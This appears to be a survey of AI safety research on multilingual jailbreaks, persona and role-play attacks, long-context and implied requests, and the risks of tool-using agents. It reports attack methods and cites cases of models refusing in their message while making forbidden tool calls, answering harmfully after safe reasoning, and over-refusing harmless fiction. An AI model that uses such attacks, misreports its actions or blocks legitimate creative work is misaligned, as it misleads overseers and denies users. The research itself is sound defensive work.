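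If this explanation is right, a model's low rate in Welsh may not last as its Welsh improves. Something similar may have happened to Olmo 3 7B in Amharic, where attack success rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after safety training that included Amharic. Neuwinger and colleagues don't explain the rise, which was an exception.

### The Swahili result

In the self-distillation study, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, had an attack success rate of 94.92% in Swahili on MultiJail. Its rates in the other nine languages ranged from 6.35% in Chinese to 22.22% in Bengali.

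Most of these failures may not be harmful answers. The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it was unsafe or if it was invalid, meaning incoherent or unrelated to the question. After they trained the model with one version of their method, its Swahili failure rate was still 63.81%, made up of 57.14 points of invalid answers and 6.67 points of unsafe answers. They did not publish the same breakdown for the untrained model. In their one example, the untrained model treated a Swahili question about sexual exploitation as one about paying for a wedding, then kept repeating the same few words.

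Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, tested Qwen3-8B on the same Swahili prompts and reported 62.86%. Their judge checked whether an answer served the harmful purpose, which should exclude gibberish. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that about a third of the answers were incoherent. But the two teams' results also differ by up to seven points in other languages, where invalid answers were rare, so their set-ups must have differed in some other way too.

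Excluding Swahili, this model averages 13.5% across the other eight non-English languages, about the same as its English rate of 13.65%. Swahili is not always a problem, since Zhang and colleagues measured only 8.25% for Google's Gemma 4 12B. Other models do have a language gap that incoherence does not explain. Llama 3 8B failed on 2.5% of English prompts, 39.4% of Javanese ones and 69.5% of Swahili ones, and the self-distillation paper reports that nearly all of the failures outside the Qwen models were unsafe answers.

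### Judges and translation

The choice of judge changes the size of these rates but does not seem to change the main pattern. In the self-distillation study, three models judged the same answers to a second test set, translated from *PKU-SafeRLHF*. For the untrained Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o put the average failure rate at 22.1%, GLM-5.2 at 19.6% and GPT-5.5 at 17.2%. Five people also checked a 3% sample and agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time, but they read machine translations into English, so their check gives little evidence about whether the judge understood the original Javanese or Bengali.

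Agreement was weaker in the template experiments. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-judge 5,000 answers. On whether a harmful prompt had succeeded, the two models' agreement with the main judge was 0.40 and 0.46, where 0 is chance. The main judge was stricter and counted partial or ambiguous help as harmful. It had found higher success rates for translated prompts than for English ones in three cases. One of the other models found the same in all three, and the other did in two.

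Bad translation of the prompts could also inflate or hide a gap. Speakers of the languages rated the template prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness, but this check covered only 11 of the 60 languages, with one or two raters in each.

### Safe reasoning followed by a harmful answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English whatever the language of the question. This could in principle close the gap, because the model would reason about every request in the language of its safety training.

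Zhang and colleagues found that safety training in English does not carry over well to other languages. They counted the cases in which a model's reasoning was safe but its final answer was harmful. For Qwen3-8B on MultiJail, this happened on 0.24% of English prompts, 5.71% of Bengali prompts and 6.67% of Nepali prompts. On a multilingual version of AdvBench, it never happened in English but happened on 13.97% of Nepali prompts.

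They then tested whether worse reasoning caused the higher attack success rates in other languages. For each non-English prompt, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning the same model had written for the English version. Across six languages, the attack success rate barely changed, going from 16.09% to 16.03% for Qwen3-8B and from 8.41% to 7.99% for Gemma 4 12B. Qwen3-8B's rate on the English prompts was 11.75%, so even with reasoning written for the English version, it gave harmful answers about four percentage points more often when the question and answer were in another language. This is good evidence that part of the gap arises when the model writes the answer.

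Safe reasoning followed by a harmful answer explains only some of the failures. Across seven languages, it accounted for about 3.8 points of Qwen3-8B's 15.5-point failure rate and 4.5 points of Gemma 4 12B's 7.9. In most of Qwen3-8B's failures, the reasoning was apparently unsafe too.

ACTR, the proposed remedy, uses reinforcement learning to reward consistency between a model's reasoning and its answer. GPT-4o-mini labels each as safe, unsafe or invalid, and the model earns a reward of 1 if both are safe or both are unsafe, so the reward does not directly favour refusing. Training changes only a small set of "safety think neurons", which matter most to the model's answers when it reasons first and matter less when it does not. Disabling these neurons raised Qwen3-8B's failure rate on MultiJail from 15.5% to 31.1%, while disabling the same number of random neurons left it at 15.9%.

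After training, the average failure rates were 1.63% for Qwen3-8B and 1.72% for Gemma 4 12B. The drop is larger than the theory predicts. Fixing every mismatch between reasoning and answer would have left Qwen3-8B at about 12%, so the training must also have made the reasoning safer or made the model refuse more in general. Training random neurons with the same reward lowered the rates nearly as much, to 1.90% and 1.86%, but caused many false refusals.

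### Training that reaches unseen languages

The self-distillation method turns the English hint described earlier into a training signal. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees the harmful prompt in, say, Bengali along with its English version and the instruction to reason in English. The student, which is the copy being trained, sees only the Bengali. Training pushes the student's predictions for each next token towards the teacher's. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the loss is

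$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\tilde{w}_t\,D\big(p_S \,\|\, p_T\big), \qquad w_t = c_t\,\big(1-p_S(y_t^*)\big)$$

$D$ measures how far the student's predictions $p_S$ are from the teacher's predictions $p_T$ at token $t$. The weight $w_t$ is large when the teacher is certain ($c_t$ close to 1) and the student gives a low probability to the teacher's preferred token, $y_t^*$. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9, the weight is 0.72 when the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, and 0.09 when the student gives it 0.9. The method rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the answer ($\tilde{w}_t$). The weighting concentrates training on the few tokens that decide whether the answer is a refusal.

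The method needs translated questions but no written answers. It depends on the model already refusing well in English, since the student can only learn what the teacher does.

Neuwinger and colleagues used a more conventional method. They built more than a million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English ones, and trained models on refusals for the harmful prompts and helpful answers for the harmless ones. They then did preference training on the models' own answers.

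The table gives the average attack success rate that each team measured in languages it had left out of training. The rows are only roughly comparable because the self-distillation rates include incoherent answers and the three teams used different judges.

| Study | Languages in training | Unseen languages tested | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* | 4 | 6 | Llama 3 8B | 28.9% | 2.5% |
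| | | | Qwen3-8B | 27.0% | 15.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 | 4 | Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 1.3% |
| | | | Gemma 4 12B | 9.4% | 5.6% |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | 44 | 16 | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| | | | Olmo 3 7B | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| | | | Apertus 8B | 11.0% | 2.3% |

None of these experiments trained or tested a cost model. A cost model used to train refusals in Swahili would have to score Swahili answers correctly, and Gureja and colleagues' results for reward models suggest that its accuracy would probably drop.

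### Does each language need its own data?

Meta came to a less hopeful conclusion with Llama 3, finding that English safety training did not carry over well enough and that each language needed its own data. This conflicts less with the 2026 experiments than it appears to, because Meta tested how well English training carries over to other languages, while the newer experiments add training in several languages and test whether the benefit extends to still more.

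Results from the models that the 2026 experiments tested without further training mostly support Meta's claim. Llama 3 8B, which had been through Meta's own safety training, still failed far more often in Swahili and Javanese than in English. According to Neuwinger and colleagues, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* also found that refusal training in English alone transfers unevenly. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 8B model that the paper's researchers had trained on refusals, and it failed on 0.1% or fewer of the MultiJail prompts, even in Arabic, Thai and Swahili. The paper's dataset covers European languages, so this looks like strong transfer from those languages to others. But Neuwinger and colleagues give no false refusal rate for that model, so its low failure rate may come from refusing too much.

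The training method also matters. In the self-distillation study, training Llama 3 8B on ordinary refusals in the same four languages reduced its failure rate in Swahili, which was not one of the four, from 69.5% to only 50.8%. With self-distillation, the rate was 4.1%. The ordinary training also cut the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2 to 17.7. Someone who had tried only that method could reasonably have concluded that safety training doesn't transfer to other languages.

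The averages for unseen languages may also overstate transfer. Most of the 16 languages that Neuwinger and colleagues held out are European, and several have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. The held-out African languages are a harder test. For Apertus 8B, attack success fell from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba and from 13.9% to 1.4% in Swahili, both of which were in the training data. It fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, which were held out. After training, Llama 3.1 8B also had a higher attack success rate in Zulu (6.4%) than in any African language it was trained on.

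On balance, safety training in a handful of languages seems able to protect many others, especially those that are related or that the model already writes well. Languages with little pretraining text and no close relatives in the safety data probably still need some safety data of their own. These conclusions are tentative because the evidence covers only a few languages and mostly models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

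### False refusals after training

The three teams checked for false refusals to very different degrees. The self-distillation paper reports no false refusal rates. Zhang and colleagues used XSTest and found that Qwen3-8B's false refusal rate rose from 4.4% to 6.4% after ACTR, and to 52.0% after the same training on random neurons. The small increase after ACTR is reassuring, but XSTest's prompts are in English, so the test would not detect new refusals of harmless questions in Nepali.

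Neuwinger and colleagues measured false refusals in every language, and the results varied by model. For Olmo 3 7B, the average rate outside English rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after the first stage of training, then fell to 19.8% after preference training. Its rate in Swahili went from 0.3% to 45.1%. The average for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.5% to 14.1%, then fell to 5.3%. Apertus 8B finished with fewer false refusals than it started with.

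Before training, Olmo refused 10.3% of the harmless English prompts, well above its rate in other languages. It refused both harmful and harmless prompts less often outside English, which is what one would expect if it had learned to refuse mainly in English.

These rates probably overstate the problem. Reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels. They often disagreed because the softened prompt still sounded harmful, so some of the "false" refusals may be reasonable. The training also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of school mathematics from 84.0% to 68.5%.

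### Prompts that mix languages

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, but safety data rarely includes such text. Llama 3's red team found that mixing languages easily led to more harmful output than using a single language. Zhang and colleagues tested only single-language prompts and named mixed-language ones as future work.

Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes unfinished work on this subject by volunteers from the AI company Cohere's research community. They generated harmful prompts in seven harm categories from recent news, mixing English with Hindi or Romanian, and native and near-native speakers checked the prompts. The volunteers tested Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model from Cohere.

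A standard benchmark that labels answers only as safe or unsafe would have rated 96% of the model's answers as safe, but the model refused only 66% of the prompts. For another 30%, it answered in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or wrote something incoherent. The team calls these answers "confused" and says that as models get better at mixed input, such answers will turn into either refusals or harmful help.

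The self-distillation study counted incoherent answers in Swahili as failures, which made Qwen3-8B look more dangerous than it was. A two-label benchmark would make the opposite error with Tiny Aya by counting its confused answers as successes. Reporting refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately would avoid both errors.

The team tentatively hypothesizes that the part of the model that triggers refusal works best on inputs that resemble English, and that mixed prompts fall outside its range. The only evidence so far is other people's findings and an experiment with a single prompt. The benchmark results come from one model and an automated judge, so the 30% may not apply elsewhere.

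### Harms that translation leaves out

Some harmful requests depend on local knowledge, such as a regional slur, a local extremist movement or the denial of a particular atrocity. Prompts translated from English usually refer to groups and events that matter in English-speaking countries. Neuwinger and colleagues tried to add local references by having a model write a "cultural card" for each language, listing relevant groups, organisations, institutions and events. After a second model checked the cards, the researchers inserted the names into the templates where they fitted.

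The localised prompts were less effective than the translated ones for five of the seven larger models on HarmBench. One possible reason is that naming a well-known extremist group makes the harm more obvious than a generic description does. The main exception was Apertus 8B, for which localised prompts succeeded more often.

With the rest of the wording held fixed, local names and generic words drew harmful answers about equally often, but not always to the same requests. Of the requests that got a harmful answer with at least one of the two, 40% to 45% got one with both, and about 45% of the rest got one only with the local name. By this count, a test that used only translation would have missed roughly a quarter of the failures.

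Culture does not explain all of that quarter, because any change to the words in a template's blanks can flip the result. In the study, testing a single generic filling per template would miss about half of the templates that can fail, so a second set of generic words might have exposed many of the same failures. Comparing local names with a second generic filling, with the same number of tries for each, would separate the effect of culture from the effect of changing the words.

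The method also starts from English requests, so it can add local names to familiar kinds of harm but is unlikely to produce kinds that English-speaking red-teamers never thought of. Finding those requires people who know the culture, and few datasets for less-resourced languages have involved them. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers published up to June 2025 and found that many relied entirely on machine translation of existing tests. About 90% of the datasets included at least one of the best-resourced languages, such as French or Spanish, but only 7.7% included any language with almost no digital text.

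## Why do role-play and assigned personas produce answers that direct requests do not?

In role-play, a model can give an answer that it would refuse to give directly, even when the request is a single English question, the form that early safety data covered best. Either the user asks the model to speak as a character, or a company assigns the character in the system prompt. Playing the part well may require something that safety training discourages, an example of what Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt call competing objectives. Ganguli and colleagues, Dai and colleagues and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 red team all found failures of this kind.

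*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives some evidence about what changes inside the model. The researchers assigned 275 roles, asked each an unrelated question, and measured how far the model's internal activity had moved from its default assistant character. They then asked a harmful question. The further the model had moved, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, and replies close to the default character were very rarely harmful. The kind of role also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

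### ChatGPT with a persona in 2023

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, assigned 90 personas to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Most were public or historical figures, and nine were bare descriptions such as "a bad person". The researchers asked each persona to say something, usually something bad, about more than 100 subjects, including countries, religions and professions. In a second test, the personas completed unfinished sentences. The two tests together produced over 500,000 texts. An automated tool rated each text from 0 to 1 for rude or disrespectful language, and the researchers kept the highest of five ratings for each persona and subject.

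| Persona | Chance of answering a request for toxic content | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| A good person | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| A normal person | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Businesspeople | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| A bad person | 0.96 | 0.62 |

The persona affected both whether the model answered and what it wrote. As "a normal person" it answered almost three times as often as with no persona, but its replies were barely more toxic. Almost any role may therefore weaken refusals somewhat, while the character determines how toxic the answers are. The toxicity scores measure offensive language, so they don't show whether a persona also makes a model more willing to give dangerous instructions.

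### The same sentence with two labels

Suppose the villain of a play, a greedy landlord, tells a tenant to take the battery out of a smoke alarm that keeps beeping. The line is harmless on stage and shows the audience what the landlord is like. The same sentence is dangerous advice when an assistant gives it to a real tenant who asks about a beeping alarm.

Safe RLHF's cost model reads the prompt as well as the answer, so in principle it could score similar sentences differently depending on how the prompt frames them. To learn this, it would need many examples in which the framing changes the label. The short prompts in BeaverTails leave little room for a scene or a character. The role-play prompts that Dai and colleagues added came from successful attacks, so they probably taught the cost model more about harmful requests disguised as fiction than about ordinary fiction.

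A cost model trained without such examples can make two opposite errors. If its scores depend mainly on wording, it gives the landlord's line a high cost, and training then discourages the assistant from writing villains. If a fictional setting lowers its scores too much, it gives real instructions inside a story a low cost. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports both errors in a guard model, which flagged harmless text that contained alarming words and missed harmful requests inside elaborate stories. Some of the test labels were also doubtful, including one that marked as unsafe a request for the driving-licence number of Frodo Baggins, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*.

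A similar confusion affects quotation. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that language models often confused mentioning harmful words with using them, and so flagged posts that quoted hate speech to rebut it. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced these errors.

Annotators need the same help. For *REINS* (2026), a method for strengthening refusals, human checkers marked an answer harmless if it was purely fictional and harmful if it gave operational detail. This rule works well for a thriller that contains usable criminal instructions, but the landlord's line is harder to label because it is both purely fictional and a concrete step. *PL-Guard* (2026) instead uses separate questions about a request, including whether it treats a dangerous topic in fiction without seeking practical help.

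In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic grouped real conversations with its assistant by subject and checked how many in each group its safety classifiers had flagged. The classifiers flagged 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, and 60% in a group that asked for an uncensored novel with extreme content. Anthropic counts both groups as ones where the classifiers may have missed violations. Some of the unflagged conversations were presumably acceptable fiction, so the true miss rate is unknown.

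### Character and companion apps

Character platforms are built around personas. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) asked characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI, 5,000 questions designed to elicit harmful answers. They asked the full set twice on each platform, once with 100 popular characters and once with 100 others. The platforms gave unsafe answers 65.1% of the time on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Villains and criminals were among the least safe characters. Popular characters were less safe than the others on 13 of the 16 platforms, so a platform that tightens its safety rules may lose users.

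The persona explains only part of this gap, because many platforms fine-tune their models for less restricted dialogue. The automated judge also rated each question and answer without the character's story, so it may have counted some lines that suited a villain as failures. Wei, Zhang and Tyson accept that unsafe content isn't always bad in fiction. But the platforms did worst on subjects such as security threats and illegal activities, with median failure rates around 80%, and a fictional setting hardly justifies giving usable criminal advice.

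*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the role of friend, partner or confidant. Each of its 1,300 settings has a simulated user, a matching companion and a situation. Another model played the user and tried to elicit a particular harmful behaviour, while the model under test was given only its own character description. The 13 harm categories include self-harm and hate speech, but also manipulation, control and infidelity, which the 14 BeaverTails categories don't list. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the conversations, and its judgments agreed closely with human labels (0.95).

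| Model playing the companion | Unsafe after one turn | Unsafe after seven turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24% | 5.39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49% | 8.12% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.72% | 9.86% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63% | 18.45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.02% | 38.98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.93% | 49.84% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.18% | 51.06% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02% | 57.91% |
| Average of all ten models | 9.80% | 28.14% |

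In 83.58% of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, the first unsafe reply came after the opening turn, so a single-turn test would have missed most of these failures. However, for every model except MiniMax-M3, the seven-turn failure rate is lower than seven independent single-turn tries would produce, so repeated chances could account for the increase.

Personas can also fade over a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of over 100 rounds. They inserted harmful and harmless questions from XSTest at different points. At the start, models with a persona answered more of the harmful questions than models without one, but also refused more of the harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they slipped out of character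 and refused harmful questions about as often as models without a persona.

The apparent conflict with the companion results may come from differences in the conversations. Here the earlier messages were harmless interviews or everyday tasks, whereas the simulated users in *CompanionSafe* pressed for harm throughout. A longer conversation alone may therefore weaken a persona's effect, while sustained pressure gives the persona more chances to cause a failure.

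### Has the effect shrunk?

The effect is small in the best current models but large in others. GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 3.80% of companion conversations, averaged over all the lengths tested, compared with 36.48% for the older GPT-4o mini. Newer models are not always safer. Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, from 2026, averaged 40.63%. Liao and colleagues didn't run the same conversations without a character, so their results don't show how much of the risk comes from the persona.

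*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison by repeating the 2023 design in Chinese on four models, collecting about 1.4 million texts. The most hostile personas made Qwen's replies about nine times as toxic as its default replies, and DeepSeek's more than ten times. These increases are larger than ChatGPT's sixfold increase, but the ratio depends heavily on the default score. Ernie's toxicity rose more than fortyfold because its default score was close to zero. A rise from 0.01 to 0.40, for example, would be fortyfold but would still end below the 0.62 that ChatGPT reached as "a bad person". For Hunyuan, which refused most often, the ratio stayed between about 1 and 1.3.

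The effect has therefore probably shrunk in the most carefully trained models, but to know for sure, researchers would need to repeat the 2023 test on successive models from one developer. Hunyuan's result also shows that a developer can suppress the effect partly by having the model refuse many requests.

### When models refuse legitimate fiction

Fiction and some kinds of teaching need characters who behave badly. In *Attention* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, a model plays someone who shares a peer's private details online so that young adults can practise objecting. The character apologises only after the player has explained why the post is harmful. The exercise would fail if the model refused to play the character or apologised at once.

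Current models still refuse some harmless creative work. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests AI tools on designing interactive stories. In its tests, Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts because its safeguards classified them as cyberattack content, and an OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Repeating the prompt sometimes worked, but in other cases the researchers had to state that the content was fictitious. This remedy is awkward because someone with a harmful request can add the same statement.

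In an older, stranger example from *MMDT* (2025), Llama 3.2 declined to write a five-sentence story about a doctor and a nurse on the grounds that it couldn't create sexually explicit content.

False refusal rates can miss unnecessary caution. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) includes a question about destroying a city in a board game. The model offered some strategy, then said it could not help destroy a real city. The judge counted this as a normal answer.

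A model can play a character poorly even when it agrees to the role. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model deducted points for lines that didn't fit the character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models had the most trouble with manipulative and deceitful characters, often replacing subtle malice with open aggression.

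Models play villains consistently but only modestly worse than paragons. Under the scoring formula, the gap equals roughly one extra penalty point per character, and a single fault adds one to five points. Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training and report that strongly safety-tuned models did especially badly as villains. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model before and after safety training, and subtle villains may be harder to write. The sharpest drop, from flawed characters to egoists, was also larger for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max than for the two Claude models they tested.

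Personas based on real identities cause a different kind of false refusal. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to rate how offensive a text was while answering as, for instance, a Black, Muslim or disabled person. Refusal rates ranged from 0.10% for one version of Llama 3.2 to 87.36% for the larger Llama 2 model. Personas explain little of the Llama 2 rate, since that model refused about 75% of the time without one. But they explain nearly all of the refusals by Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which refused 13.18% of the time with a persona and almost never without one. Across most models, Black and white personas led to the most refusals, and transgender and Muslim personas also ranked high.

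### Training models to tell the difference

Training a model to play a role can weaken its refusals, even if the training data isn't meant to be harmful. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B separately on 95 roles. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, and it fell further for villains.

Their remedy, SaRFT, looks for the training examples that do the damage. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it compares two scores:

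$$s_{\text{role}} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{role}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad s_{\text{unsafe}} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{role}}$ is the probability when its system prompt describes the character, and $\pi_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the probability when the prompt also tells it to be unsafe. If the character description makes an answer twice as likely and the unsafe prompt makes it four times as likely, the scores are 0.69 and 1.39. SaRFT flags the example because the second score is higher. The model still learns the role from all the examples, but a penalty on the flagged ones keeps its predictions close to the original model's.

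The table gives the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests, for models trained on ten of the roles.

| Model | Before role training | After ordinary role training | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.06% | 72.97% | 87.08% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.31% | 81.31% | 91.98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.10% | 91.44% | 95.15% |

Role-play scores were nearly the same with either kind of training, so the extra safety did little harm to acting ability. But the safety tests counted only refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show whether the models could still write a convincing villain's threat while withholding real instructions.

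*CompanionSafe* comes closer to training models to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones by the same character. Liao and colleagues took the part of each failed conversation before the first harmful reply as a safe example, and the same part with that reply added as an unsafe one. The same character and scene appear under both labels, so a model can't succeed by treating the character as a sign of harm. A guard model trained on these examples scored 68.31 out of 100 at identifying companion harms, about 31 points more than an open guard model from OpenAI given the same policy. Developers could build training data for a cost model in the same way, using harmless and harmful replies from one character.

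Developers can also write the boundary into the role. One test role in *RoleFUZZER* (2026) has to stay in character during fictional conflict but calm things down immediately if the player asks to stop, shows real distress or says they are under 18. Single question-and-answer pairs would not teach a cost model this rule, because the signal to stop may come many messages after the story begins.

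## What goes wrong with long inputs and with tools?

When a user pastes in a report or asks an assistant to go through their email, most of what the model reads was written by someone else. That text may contain harmful material, or instructions that the user never gave. Early safety data consisted mostly of short messages from users and included almost no text like this.

### Safety and the length of the input

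A language model tends to continue patterns in its input, so a long prompt with many examples of an assistant answering harmful questions can weaken its refusals, as *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes. Ordinary documents without this pattern can also make a model less safe.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen models on long inputs, using 1,543 texts from the web that averaged 5,424 words. For each text, annotators wrote an instruction likely to draw an unsafe answer, such as a request to exaggerate a patient's mild fever for personal gain. Each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. The models also received each instruction without the text.

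Requiring two safe answers lowers the score even if the text makes no difference. A model that answers safely 90% of the time would answer safely on both tries only 81% of the time if the tries were independent. The last column of the table gives the corresponding figure for each model.

| Model | Safe without the text | Safe with the text | Expected from two independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
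| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The stricter count could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, but not for the smaller Llama model. Two answers to the same instruction probably agree more often than independent tries would, so the figures in the last column are likely too low, and the text's real effect is likely somewhat larger than they suggest.

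Lu and colleagues then varied the text and found that models were least safe when it was about the same subject as the instruction. Random words and unrelated documents reduced safety less, and by similar amounts. The two GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words, which were the most relevant, and then changed little as the text grew, while the Llama 3.1 models kept getting less safe. Even 500 words would exceed the 512-token limit on Dai and colleagues' training examples, so their cost model could not have learned from inputs that long.

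Long texts also make answers harder to judge. An answer that repeats a cyberattack method from a document to explain the defence is safe, but a judge that handles the document poorly may flag it. On 500 test cases, Llama Guard 3 was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for a system that first summarised the document and listed the possible risks.

### Harm that the text states and harm that it implies

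Length alone seems to weaken safety less than indirect requests do. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 harmful requests in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. One version stated the request word for word, and three others only implied it. The study tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Amount of surrounding text | Safe when the request is explicit | Safe when the text implies it |
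|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52–60% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 40–46% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 40–45% |

These figures are averages over the models, and the ranges cover the three implied versions. Most of the loss appears before any text is added, and the averages barely change from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. But the models differ widely. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 was safe in 75% to 82% of the implied cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 2% to 14%. Gemini 3 Flash also fell from 100% to 55% on explicit requests, so length does matter for some models.

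The models could piece together harmless goals of the same form with high accuracy, so poor comprehension doesn't explain why they often failed to refuse harmful ones. Letting them reason longer reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them, and it used more compute.

Other tests check whether a model notices harmful passages. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were hateful, offensive or toxic. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and they missed implied abuse more often than open insults.

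A short test would have been misleading about these models. When Llama 3 8B read sentences one at a time, it caught 89% of the hateful ones in one dataset, but it flagged 71% of all the sentences when only 38% were hateful. In the long lists, the models flagged closer to the right number of sentences but often chose the wrong ones. Safe RLHF's cost model is about the same size as these models and had no long documents in its training data, so it would probably have similar trouble.

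The evidence is mixed on where a harmful passage does the most damage. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that models generally detected harm best at the beginning. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave the most harmful responses when the passage was in the middle, while two older models did better with it there than at the beginning. Fu and colleagues saw little effect of position. A test that always puts the harmful passage in the same place could therefore miss some models' failures.

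### Why a score on text misses harm done by an action

When a model uses a tool, it issues a command, such as a search or a bank transfer, and the command can do harm even if the words around it are harmless. Whether it does depends on details that a text score may not take into account:

- **Arguments**, the details that fill in a command. The same database search can fetch a summary of a drug's side effects or the records of individual patients.
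- **Order.** Deleting a folder is harmless after somebody has copied it and harmful before.
- **Effects.** Marking an email as read is trivial, unless the email contains a contract deadline that the user will now miss.

Two steps that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together. Suppose a family keeps its photos on a laptop and in an online account. One parent asks an assistant to free up space on the laptop, and it deletes the photos there because there are copies online. A week later the other parent asks it to reduce the cost of the online account, and it deletes the online copies, relying on an old note that the photos are on the laptop. Either deletion alone would have left the family with a copy, but together they lose the photos.

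A cost model would probably rate each of these routine commands as harmless. Even a scorer given each full conversation might miss the harm, because the two requests came in separate sessions. It would need a record of what was stored in both places just before the second deletion.

The problem also arises with deliberate attacks. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) cite an experiment in which attacks made up of individually harmless tool calls succeeded more than 90% of the time.

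Their own experiment compared what six models wrote with what the models did when given simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and drug research. It covered 17,420 interactions and used fixed rules to define the forbidden tool calls. Sometimes a model tried a forbidden call but refused in its final message. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of the harmful tests.

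GPT-5.2 had the widest gap between its messages and its tool calls. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, it refused in its final message 266 times, and in 211 of those cases it had also attempted a forbidden call. In some cases its message redacted personal data while the command contained the real values. A scorer that read only the message would have rated these responses as good refusals, and training on that score would have rewarded them.

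Some of the models may have looked something up before deciding to refuse. Refusing at that point is too late to protect private records, but it is a less serious failure than refusing and then continuing with the request anyway. In four of the six fields, the rules also counted any use of a data-access tool as forbidden. The rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of responses to harmless requests, and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, which called tools very readily.

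### Harmful requests from the user

An agent can do harm because the user asks for it or because someone else has planted an instruction in what the agent reads. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the main early benchmark for harmful user requests, contains 110 malicious tasks, expanded to 440 by varying their wording. The tasks cover 11 harm categories, including fraud, harassment and disinformation. Each task needs two to eight simulated tools and has a harmless counterpart.

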